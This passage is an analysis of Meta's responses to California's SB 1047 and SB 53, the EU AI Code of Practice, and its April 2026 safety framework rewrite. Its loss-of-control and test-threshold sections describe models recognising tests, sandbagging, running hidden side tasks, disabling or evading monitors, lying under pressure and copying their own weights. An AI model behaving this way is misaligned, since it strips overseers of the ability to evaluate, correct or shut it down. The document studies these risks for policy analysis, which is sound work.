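Sherman's complaint about testing comes closest to contradicting the Seoul promise. He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill would require, and that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Weeks earlier, Meta had promised to set thresholds, test its models against them and hold back any model that stayed above them. If nobody could test for such risks, Meta could not have kept that promise.

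A more charitable reading is that Meta could make a judgement for its own purposes but thought it unfair for the state to punish a company without an agreed yardstick. On this reading, Meta disputed the remedy but not the risk. The objection was strong in June, when the bill called for tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance", but weaker once the standard was reasonable care, with a developer's practices compared to those of its peers. When members of Congress raised the same point, Gandhi replied that leading developers had already agreed to such tests and that the federal standards institute, NIST, had published guidance in July. Meta's later conduct partly supports him, because in its 2025 Framework Meta admits that definitive measures are lacking and relies on expert judgement anyway.

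Meta argued that SB 1047's effect on open release would reduce safety and impose costs on smaller firms. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, Sherman wrote that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe" and jeopardise the open models on which startups and small businesses rely. Wiener replied to Meta, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were broadly true, but they did not address part of Meta's complaint. A startup that could not afford to train a covered model might still lose access to a free one if Meta decided that publishing it was too risky. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that developers could release any covered model openly after testing its safety and reaching a reasonable judgement about the result.

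That condition would have been hardest to meet for open-weight releases, but Meta's own Framework creates the same obstacle for them. Under the bill, though, Meta would no longer have made the final decision.

Meta also objected to being held liable for what other people did with its models. According to LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, the company argued that fear of being held responsible for every use would make developers less likely to release AI software as open source. Senator Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter to two investment firms that had made similar arguments, pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under tort law, the civil law of wrongful injury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* likewise held that the bill largely clarified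 a duty of care that developers already had.

The senator overstated his case when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, since the June version already allowed action over an imminent threat. He was right that the bill did not make developers liable for every misuse. The August text covered only harm that a developer had caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example that a developer would not be liable for the acts of an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Meta's position is also awkward. Every catastrophe in its 2025 Framework involves somebody else misusing the model, so Meta accepts that preventing misuse is partly its job, yet it resisted legal responsibility if prevention failed.

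Other opponents went further and opposed any regulation of models. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". This argument accepts that people might use AI to do terrible things, but would aim the law at them and leave developers alone. Meta could hardly have adopted it in full, because it had just promised to restrict models before anyone had misused them. Wiener made a similar point about the industry generally, saying that the large developers had already publicly committed to the testing that the bill would require.

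The last objection, "regulatory fragmentation", was about which level of government should regulate AI and the cost of complying with different rules in different states. It is consistent with the companies' promise in Seoul to work with their national governments. OpenAI argued more bluntly that AI safety should be left to the federal government. According to IAPP, Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle it, but said that Congress had not acted and he doubted that it would. Federal law would override the bill wherever the two conflicted. Gandhi told the members of Congress who opposed the bill to write a federal law against the same risks, and whether someone supports such a law is a fair test of anyone who makes this objection.

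Anthropic, another Seoul signatory, responded differently from Meta. In July it proposed amendments, asking the state, among other things, to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and to drop enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener said his August changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. A developer could therefore share some of Meta's concerns about the June draft and still try to fix the bill.

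### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mostly for reasons that Meta had not given. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

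The complaint about size would apply equally to the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. Newsom was closer to Meta's position when he warned about curtailing innovation and said that regulation should be based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. He did not mention open-source models or developers' liability for misuse. He disagreed with Meta about state action, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

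Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the consequences for bad actors had to be clear and enforceable. A year later he signed SB 53, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the first state bill aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law.

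## Two rules that ask for a published safety framework: the EU Code and California's SB 53

Two later rules ask developers to write their own safety frameworks, as Meta had done in its 2025 Framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to send their frameworks to the regulator and publish a summary where that helps to manage the risks. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September, requires the largest developers to publish the framework itself. Meta refused to sign the Code but called SB 53 "a positive step". An objection to safety frameworks as such would have applied to both, so Meta must have treated them differently because of their other provisions or for a reason other than safety.

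### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The Code is a guide to complying with the AI Act, an EU law that came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could damage public health, safety or fundamental rights across the Union. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Meta reports using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024.

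Article 55 of the Act gives these providers four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Meta would have these duties for a frontier model whether it released the model openly or kept it on its own servers. The Act exempts genuinely open-source models from part of Article 53, which deals with documentation and copyright, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

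The Act doesn't specify, for example, how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted the Code to fill in such details, in three separately authored chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it used other methods.

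### The safety chapter beside Meta's Framework

The safety chapter sets out a process much like Meta's own, ending in a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must take corrective action immediately if the risk is unacceptable, and submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before the company can launch.

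The differences are mostly about which risks count and who checks the work.

| Subject | Meta's 2025 Framework | What the safety chapter would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Three levels, which Meta defines and applies | Meta would have to justify its limits to the AI Office |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, large-scale scams, chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control, harmful manipulation, and radiological and nuclear weapons |
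| Outside evaluation | Experts take part where Meta finds it relevant | Independent evaluators test the model, with limited exceptions |
| Report on each model | An intention to keep publishing model cards and research | A full report to the AI Office before release |
| Responsibility within the company | Review teams and a leadership team | Defined roles for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk |
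| Serious incidents | No procedure for reporting them to a regulator | First reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Code's requirement for outside evaluation would have changed Meta's practice most. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the drafters had discussed dropping this requirement but kept it in the final version. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed, or if no qualified evaluator is available. If Meta's own testers found that a model gave no significant uplift towards a biological weapon and rated its risk moderate, Meta could release it under its own Framework. The Code would normally have required outside evaluators to test the model too, and the regulator would have had both sets of results.

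Companies also have less control over the standard of care. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with something simpler. A company could not meet that standard just by writing an undemanding procedure and following it.

Commitment 8 of the Code covers responsibility within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four functions that a company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In most risk management, the owner of a risk decides how to deal with it, and someone independent of the owner provides assurance by checking whether the controls work. The company must also give the people with these functions enough staff,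 money, information and computing power. These duties would have filled some of the governance gaps for which the SaferAI study marked Meta down.

### Why Joel Kaplan said no

Joel Kaplan, Nick Clegg's successor as Meta's head of global policy, first rejected the Code on 4 February 2025, one day after Meta published its Framework. At a Meta event in Brussels, he called the draft "unworkable and infeasible", according to *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (Stieffatre, 2025), which cites Bloomberg. He also complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models. *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him objecting that the draft went beyond the AI Act and saying that Meta would not sign it as it stood.

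The timing looks bad for Meta, but the draft was unfinished, and a company can publish its own risk limits while disliking someone else's list of procedures. Kaplan was also speaking during a wider dispute. At the same event, he argued that European action against American technology companies was pushing the continent "to the sidelines", and a month earlier Zuckerberg had promised to work with President Trump against countries trying to rein in social media.

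The final refusal came on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the finished Code. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, gives three reasons from Kaplan's statement:

- the Code created legal uncertainties for developers;
- it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act";
- it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

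TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* adds that Kaplan cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens and Airbus, asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock". In giving these reasons, Kaplan mentioned neither the safety chapter nor copyright. He also did not call the risks imaginary or say that developers could not test for them. Either claim would have contradicted Meta's own Framework.

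Copyright comes up most clearly in the rest of Meta's lobbying. The draft Code circulating in February 2025 called for "reasonable efforts" to check whether third-party datasets respected copyright, and Fortune (2025) reported that Google and Meta heavily criticized that draft. In Germany, companies have to enter their lobbying in a public register. The Bundestag's entry for Meta's subsidiary, *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), calls for a pause in implementing the AI Act and for better coherence with two existing EU laws, the Copyright Directive and the Digital Services Act. It does not single out tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

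The safety chapter may still have been part of the problem. Article 55 requires evaluations but does not say that an outsider must carry them out, so compulsory external evaluation plausibly goes beyond the Act. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association that includes Meta, singled out this measure as disproportionate. It also called the whole safety chapter "overly prescriptive", though it granted that the drafters had made it clearer. But the association speaks for many companies, so we cannot tell from its statement what mattered most to Meta.

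Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty had some substance. More than a year after the Code appeared, the Commission published a study on how to interpret Commitment 8, which found that the measure on defining responsibilities most needed clarification and offered a detailed checklist. But not signing does little to reduce that uncertainty, because a company outside the Code has only the broader wording of the Act to go by.

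xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a middle course. It signed the safety chapter alone, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright. It said at the time that it supported AI safety and regarded the copyright provisions as an overreach. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its only difficulty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that there is no deadline for signing, so the choice remained open after July 2025.

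Meta's refusal therefore covered the safety chapter, even though Meta gave no reason specific to it. Of the nine American companies that made the Seoul commitments, six signed the whole Code and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The other two, Meta and Inflection AI, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Mistral AI and IBM, which both release open weights, are on the list, although signing the safety chapter commits a developer to little if its models pose no systemic risk.

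### What binds a company that does not sign

The Act still applies to Meta, but by refusing to sign the Code, the company gave up a recognised way of showing compliance. It must use other adequate means to convince the Commission that it complies, and Kroet reported in July 2025 that companies that didn't sign could expect more inspections.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Since then, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Meta's revenue was about $164.5 billion in 2024, so 3% would be roughly $4.9 billion.

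The AI Office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions on Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Companies could have prepared by signing the Code or by complying with its three chapters in another way. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

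That second option means Meta's refusal to sign matters less in practice than it sounded. A non-signatory can still do everything in the safety chapter. It could also take a different approach, but it would then have to explain why that approach is just as good. If Meta's method left out loss of control, for instance, Meta would have to defend the omission, because the Act, according to Xinhua's summary, requires the most advanced providers to address that risk.

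Meta was still pressing for changes in 2026. Its German subsidiary had sent officials and members of parliament a paper titled "Why Europe needs to 'Stop the Clock' and rethink the AI Act" in May and June 2025. In the opening, which the Bundestag (2026) reproduces in its lobbying register, Meta says the Act imposes onerous obligations and warns of setbacks to growth. It adds that regulation should "not only protect from risk" but also help European businesses develop and adopt AI. In this wording, Meta accepts that regulation has a protective role but objects to the burden it imposes.

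In September 2025, after refusing to sign the Code, Meta sent the German economics ministry another paper. According to the Bundestag's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), the paper sought to have the Code, the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models and its transparency templates revised and harmonised. Meta's subsidiary registered two further papers, sent to the digital ministry in February and March 2026, under its request for a pause. That request was still in the register on 31 August, four weeks after enforcement had begun.

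The EU gave some other companies more time through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those in sensitive uses, until December 2027, and for systems that form part of regulated products until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead, so in late 2026 Meta had to meet the Act's safety duties for any new frontier model it offered in the EU. It had to do so without the Code's ready-made evidence of compliance, and the Commission had the power to judge whether it had done enough.

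### How SB 53 turns a company's framework into a duty

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and Senator Wiener refocused his approach on transparency. SB 53, whose full name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026.

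SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Meta's revenue is many times that amount, so whether the law applies to it depends on how much computing it uses to train a model.

Such a developer must publish a framework on its website, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to explain how the company:

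- sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk;
- applies mitigations and judges whether they are good enough before a release or extensive internal use;
- uses outsiders to assess risks and mitigations;
- protects unreleased weights;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- organises internal governance so that staff carry these processes out;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

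SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. To comply, Meta would have had to add provisions on loss of control and internal use to its 2025 Framework.

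A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must say what kind of material it removed and why. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its own framework.

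Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a case where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

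Developers may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks for warning the attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose Meta had rated a model high risk and released it anyway while its 2025 Framework was still in force. In 2025, it would have broken a promise. From January 2026, it would also have broken California law, if SB 53 covered Meta, and the attorney general could have sued. But Meta could first have rewritten the Framework to allow the release, since SB 53 requires a developer only to publish a material change within 30 days and justify it. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the commercial value of a release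 for a company that spends billions on computing. Bad publicity and a lawsuit might well deter Meta more.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill was meant to codify the voluntary commitments of developers "like Meta, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic" and to create "a level playing field". That argument should appeal to any company that intends to keep its commitments, because the law reduces the advantage rivals would gain by breaking theirs.

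### Meta's response to SB 53

Before SB 53 was signed, Meta kept a lower profile than it had on SB 1047. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic supported the revised bill, while Meta and OpenAI did not publicly oppose it. That rules out an open campaign like Meta's letter of June 2024, but Meta may still have lobbied privately or objected through a trade group.

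After California signed SB 53, Meta's spokesperson Christopher Sgro called it a positive step toward "balanced AI regulation", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The law makes a company's safety framework enforceable, so Meta could hardly have praised it, even cautiously, if it believed that nobody should ever punish a developer for departing from its own safety policy.

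Meta's praise for SB 53 is weaker evidence of what it would accept in a stricter law. SB 53 contains almost nothing that Meta had attacked in SB 1047. It has no general duty of reasonable care, release ban, shutdown requirement or responsibility for altered copies. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. A company also gives up much less by praising a law that has already passed than by helping to pass it.

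### Federal preemption and the state campaigns

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the US Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Supporters of preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, said it would spare developers a patchwork of different state rules, which was also one of Meta's objections to SB 1047. The ban would probably have blocked SB 53, which Meta praised three months after the vote.

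Meta also created political committees to spend on state elections. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, it announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose stated aim was to back candidates of either party who favoured AI innovation over heavy regulation. In September it added the American Technology Excellence Project for races in other states. That committee's stated aims were to defend American technology companies, promote progress in AI and put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The stated aims of both committees concern regulation in general and include no position on catastrophic risk.

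### What Meta opposed, tolerated and accepted

| Feature | Meta's position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | | |
| The AI Act's timetable | Opposed | Requests for a pause from May 2025, still in the register in August 2026 |
| The Code as a whole | Opposed | Refusal to sign any chapter, and a later request to revise it |
| Copyright duties | Opposed in part | Criticism of a draft, and the request for coherence with existing copyright law |
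| External evaluation and other details of the safety chapter | Not accepted, with no specific reason | General complaints about scope and legal uncertainty |
| A public regulator | Accepted in Germany | Support for the Federal Network Agency as the national authority, with a "lean" implementation |
| **California** | | |
| A published framework that the company must follow | Accepted after the signature | The statement calling SB 53 a positive step |
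| Incident reports, whistleblower protection and penalties | Tolerated | The same general praise, and no public opposition before the signature |
| Regulation by individual states | Opposed in general | Reported lobbying for a ten-year ban |

Meta's support for the German agency is limited evidence that it accepts external enforcement, because the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The penalties in SB 53 are stronger evidence that Meta could accept some external enforcement, at least where it wrote the standard and could lose at most $1 million per violation.

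The two rules differ most in who decides whether a framework is good enough. In California, the company sets its own threshold and the state checks that the company keeps to it. In the EU, outsiders can also ask whether the threshold, tests and safeguards are adequate, and the possible fine is thousands of times larger. Meta's conduct is consistent with a preference for California's approach. It is also consistent with Meta objecting to the copyright rules and European regulation, with the safety chapter incidental, although xAI had a similar complaint about copyright and still signed the safety chapter.

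## How Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026

On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced its 2025 Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework version 2 and launched Muse Spark. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is fair for the range of models and dangers the framework covers and for what Meta commits to publish. It is less convincing for what happens after a bad test result, because Meta removed the words "Stop" and "Do not release".

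Meta appended a change log that describes the main changes but barely explains them. Meta promises in the framework to record a justification for every change, yet the log gives no reason for replacing the main test for dangerous models. The announcement gives only a general reason, that safety has to scale with the technology. The log also doesn't mention that Meta removed its reference to the Seoul commitments, which it had cited in the opening lines of the 2025 version, and a sentence about intending to continue releasing models openly. As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have published a later version.

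### What the new labels change

Meta changed the label for the critical level from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the label for the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The new labels seem to permit what the old ones prohibited, but the rules themselves changed less, because the 2025 version already let work resume after mitigation.

The rewrite makes little practical difference at the high risk level. Both versions allow a release only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. But Meta now assigns the risk level before applying safeguards and assesses the residual risk separately, so it can release a model while still describing it as high risk.

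At the critical level, Meta made the condition for resuming work stricter in one place and vaguer in another. In 2025, development could continue once staff had identified adequate mitigations. Meta now requires safeguards to be "defined, implemented and validated" and to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. But the table of risk levels allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta does not define "acceptable", so a manager who wanted to continue training could rely on the table.

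Meta loosened the rules on access too. The 2025 table restricted access to a critical model to a small number of experts, and to a high-risk one to a core research team. The new table requires "heightened access controls" at both levels and leaves the details to Meta's officers. Meta says the security needed for a critical model, including tight limits on who can reach the weights, is incompatible with active development, so the rule is in effect still a pause, though a less obvious one. An employee who saw training continue under the "Stop" rule would have had good reason to suspect a breach, but under "Develop with Mitigations" they would also need to know whether anyone had validated the safeguards.

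Meta made the framework stricter by deleting a procedure that let it lower a model's risk rating from critical to high after adding an overlooked barrier to its list of scenarios. It also now tries to simulate the whole route to a catastrophe instead of one essential part, so it is less likely to overlook a barrier. Meta can still add or remove scenarios in later versions of the framework.

### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

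The new main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. A getaway driver is a material factor in a robbery even if the gang could have hired someone else. Under the 2025 test for critical risk, a model would not have qualified if something else could have played the same role.

A model can now reach the critical level in two ways:

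- continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, for example because someone might steal the weights;
- deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context.

The second route therefore still uses the phrase "uniquely enable", but Meta deleted the sentence that tied it to "this particular model". Meta also counts novel catastrophic risks that it cannot adequately describe or put limits on, so Meta's lack of knowledge about a risk can now count against a model.

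The change log is slightly misleading about the high level. It presents "substantially contribute" as a replacement for "uniquely enable" at both levels, but the high level never required uniqueness. The 2025 test was whether a model gave "significant uplift", and Meta has not quantified either "significant" or "material". The baseline that testers use matters more for this level.

Meta widened several scenarios as well. The company network that an AI would have to break into now needs only the security typical of its kind, rather than state-of-the-art protection. The outcome involving highly skilled groups and known high-impact agents now includes chemical as well as biological weapons. Meta narrowed the cyber outcomes in one respect, since each now requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

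The 2026 framework counts a model as frontier AI if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the framework's risk areas, or if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The 2025 definition required a model to beat every rival, which could have left out a company that was catching up. The new definition closes that gap.

### Two baselines in one document

Meta changed the "net new" condition, which decides whether the framework covers a catastrophe. Meta used to compare the outcome with what people could do using existing tools and resources. It now compares it with what they could do using existing tools but "without access to general-purpose AI". A catastrophe can therefore no longer fall outside the framework just because a rival's dangerous model has made it achievable.

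The cyber scenarios have a similar baseline. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of an AI attack with the price of criminal services on the black market. It now compares cost and time with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This most naturally means a world without any frontier models, but Meta's glossary defines "Frontier AI" as a model that Meta itself is developing. Under that definition, the baseline would still include rivals' models.

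Meta did not make the same correction to its definition of an uplift study, which still allows the control group to use existing AI models. An uplift study and the net-new condition can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and Meta does not say which takes precedence.

### One model under both versions

Suppose Meta builds a model that is about as useful for making a known biological weapon as two rival models already on sale. An untrained group completes a crucial laboratory procedure 4% of the time with textbooks and the internet, 15% with either rival model and 16% with Meta's. The rivals' safeguards are too weak to stop the group from getting this help.

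| Question | 2025 Framework | 2026 Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Doubtful, since it matches its rivals without clearly exceeding them | Yes, if it is likely to be more capable in biology than Meta's earlier models |
| Is the outcome still on the list? | Meta could remove it, because rivals have made it achievable | Yes, because the group could not reliably achieve it without general-purpose AI |
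| Would deployment uniquely enable the scenario? | No, the group could use a rival | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Does the model reach the high level? | Probably not, with an uplift of one percentage point over existing models | Probably, because it makes the group four times as likely to succeed as with no AI |
| Can Meta offer it on its own servers? | Yes | Only after its safeguards pass |
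| Can Meta publish the weights? | Yes | Only if the safeguards survive retraining by users |

The 2026 text would probably lead to a high rating, but it doesn't require one because of the uplift study. If Meta gave the control group a rival model, it would find the same one-point difference as in 2025, and its officers might conclude that the new model was not a material factor. But Meta says that, where possible, it compares biological and chemical results with levels of performance that would remove an existing bottleneck, such as the performance of experts, and a rival's model doesn't change that comparison.

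The model might even count as critical, because Meta's biological criteria include help that a model could give before full deployment, for instance after someone stole the weights. A stolen copy without safeguards could be more useful to an attacker than a rival's product that sometimes refuses requests.

The two versions differ most on open release. Meta's explicit promise to stress-test safeguards previously did not cover models meant for external release. It now covers models generally, and for open-weight models the testers must consider attackers who can retrain the model. Meta also commits to training such a model further in the dangerous subject, to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

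### Loss of control

In addition to the misuse risks it covered in 2025, Meta's framework now covers situations in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta looks at whether two controls still work, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in use, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow.

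The first safeguard could fail if AI speeds up research so much that evaluators cannot keep up, or if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second could fail if a model disables its monitors or learns to behave well only where it is monitored. Meta assumes that a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophe, so it treats the failure of either safeguard as serious enough to act on.

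Testing starts with fairly simple tasks, which Meta calls capability checkpoints. They include completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, deliberately changing performance on a test, and carrying out a hidden side task alongside the one a user requested. A model that meets none of the checkpoints is rated moderate or lower, while one that meets any of them moves on to harder tests, such as doing the research work of a senior engineer or evading a monitoring system without detection.

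These thresholds don't cover some of the most familiar AI risks, which Meta lists only as "emerging" threats. They include models copying their own weights to another computer, models acquiring money and computing power for themselves, and people gradually becoming too dependent on AI to supervise it. Meta considers the methods for measuring these dangers too immature. The list also includes AI control of physical systems such as drone swarms. Meta puts radiological and nuclear weapons there too, because it considers obtaining the material an attacker's main obstacle.

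### What the numerical limits can show

In 2025, Meta described its thresholds almost entirely in words. The new version contains several numbers, most of them examples that Meta can change.

| Test | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hacking challenges | 75% success within ten attempts, in any category | Harder tests, and a provisional high rating until they are complete |
| BioTIER | At least 80% refusals or safe answers, and 40% under attack | Part of the evidence needed to release a model rated above moderate |
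| MASK | At least 40% | Part of the judgement on loss of control |
| Agent Misalignment | At most 50% | Part of the judgement on loss of control |

The hacking challenges are exercises known as "capture the flag", in which a model breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. If it has a chance $p$ of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

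$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

This reaches 75% when $p$ is about 0.13, so a model that fails 87% of its individual attempts can trigger the harder tests. That makes this a sensitive first screen. A low score from a model with suitable tools is reasonable evidence that it could not manage a major attack. A high score is much weaker evidence that it could, because the exercises have few defences and the model might have seen published solutions during training.

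To reach a high rating after that, the model must do something closer to a real attack. Meta's examples are breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert, at least once in ten attempts, or producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta gives no comparable figure for large-scale fraud, and leaves its experts to identify the bottlenecks to such fraud and set a threshold for each.

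BioTIER measures a model's safeguards rather than its skill. It contains material that could support the development of biological weapons, and testers count how often the model refuses or gives a safe answer. A model can answer 20% of dangerous requests unsafely and still meet the ordinary limit. When testers use methods to get round the refusals, it needs to respond safely to only 40%. Meta writes that the model must meet this 40% threshold against "all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection. That could mean the model must respond safely to 40% of requests under each attack, or that every attack must fail on the same 40% of requests, which is harder to achieve.

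These limits are weak given that Meta also demands "reliable refusal". An attacker can rephrase a request or try another method, and an average score doesn't show whether the unsafe answers contain trivial facts or the one step the attacker was missing. Meta says that it may raise the limits where the risk is greater and that it concentrates on the topics most likely to cause real harm. It can also watch for repeated attempts on its own servers, but not when others run open weights on theirs, so for open weights the score alone is very little evidence of reliable refusal.

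MASK is a test of honesty in which testers establish what a model appears to believe, then pressure it to say something else. A low score is evidence that the model will say things it believes are false, but a high score doesn't guarantee honesty in unfamiliar situations. Meta does not explain how it calculates the score. If the score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, a model could lie in 60% of them and pass.

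Meta gives even less detail about Agent Misalignment. The name and upper limit suggest that it measures how often a model takes harmful actions while working as an agent, that is, carrying out a series of steps by itself. If so, the limit would allow such actions in half of the trials. The scenarios probably put the model under unusual pressure, so neither figure should be read as a forecast of everyday behaviour.

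The two limits apply only to models that reach certain capability checkpoints, and Meta treats the results as one input to a "holistic assessment". All four numbers make it easier for outsiders to question a decision, but only the hacking threshold has an automatic consequence.

### Named officers and published reports

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Meta now gives responsibility to its Chief AI Officer and a subordinate, the Director of Alignment and Risk, who together assign the risk level. It is less clear who approves releases, because one passage lets either of them do so while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

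Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta is accelerating its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer. The person with the final say on safety is therefore also responsible for advancing the company's AI. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend instead that the executive who monitors risk have no responsibility for research or product development. At Meta, an internal governance team also periodically reviews risk management, and the board of directors oversees compliance. Naming the officers doesn't make the decision independent, but it does make it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards.

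Meta's most useful addition for outsiders is the preparedness report, which it promises to publish for each release of a frontier model, closed or open. Each report must cover the test results, known weaknesses in the tests, undesirable behaviour that training has encouraged, the safeguards, and the reasons for the decision to release the model. Meta must update the report if, for example, it later publishes the weights of a closed model or the model is involved in a major incident.

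Meta has some flexibility over when it reports. It will publish "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and it may first try a model on a small percentage of users after a preliminary assessment. It reports on that trial when it releases the model more widely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report no later than deployment, which includes making a new model available to a third party for use. A public trial may well count as deployment.

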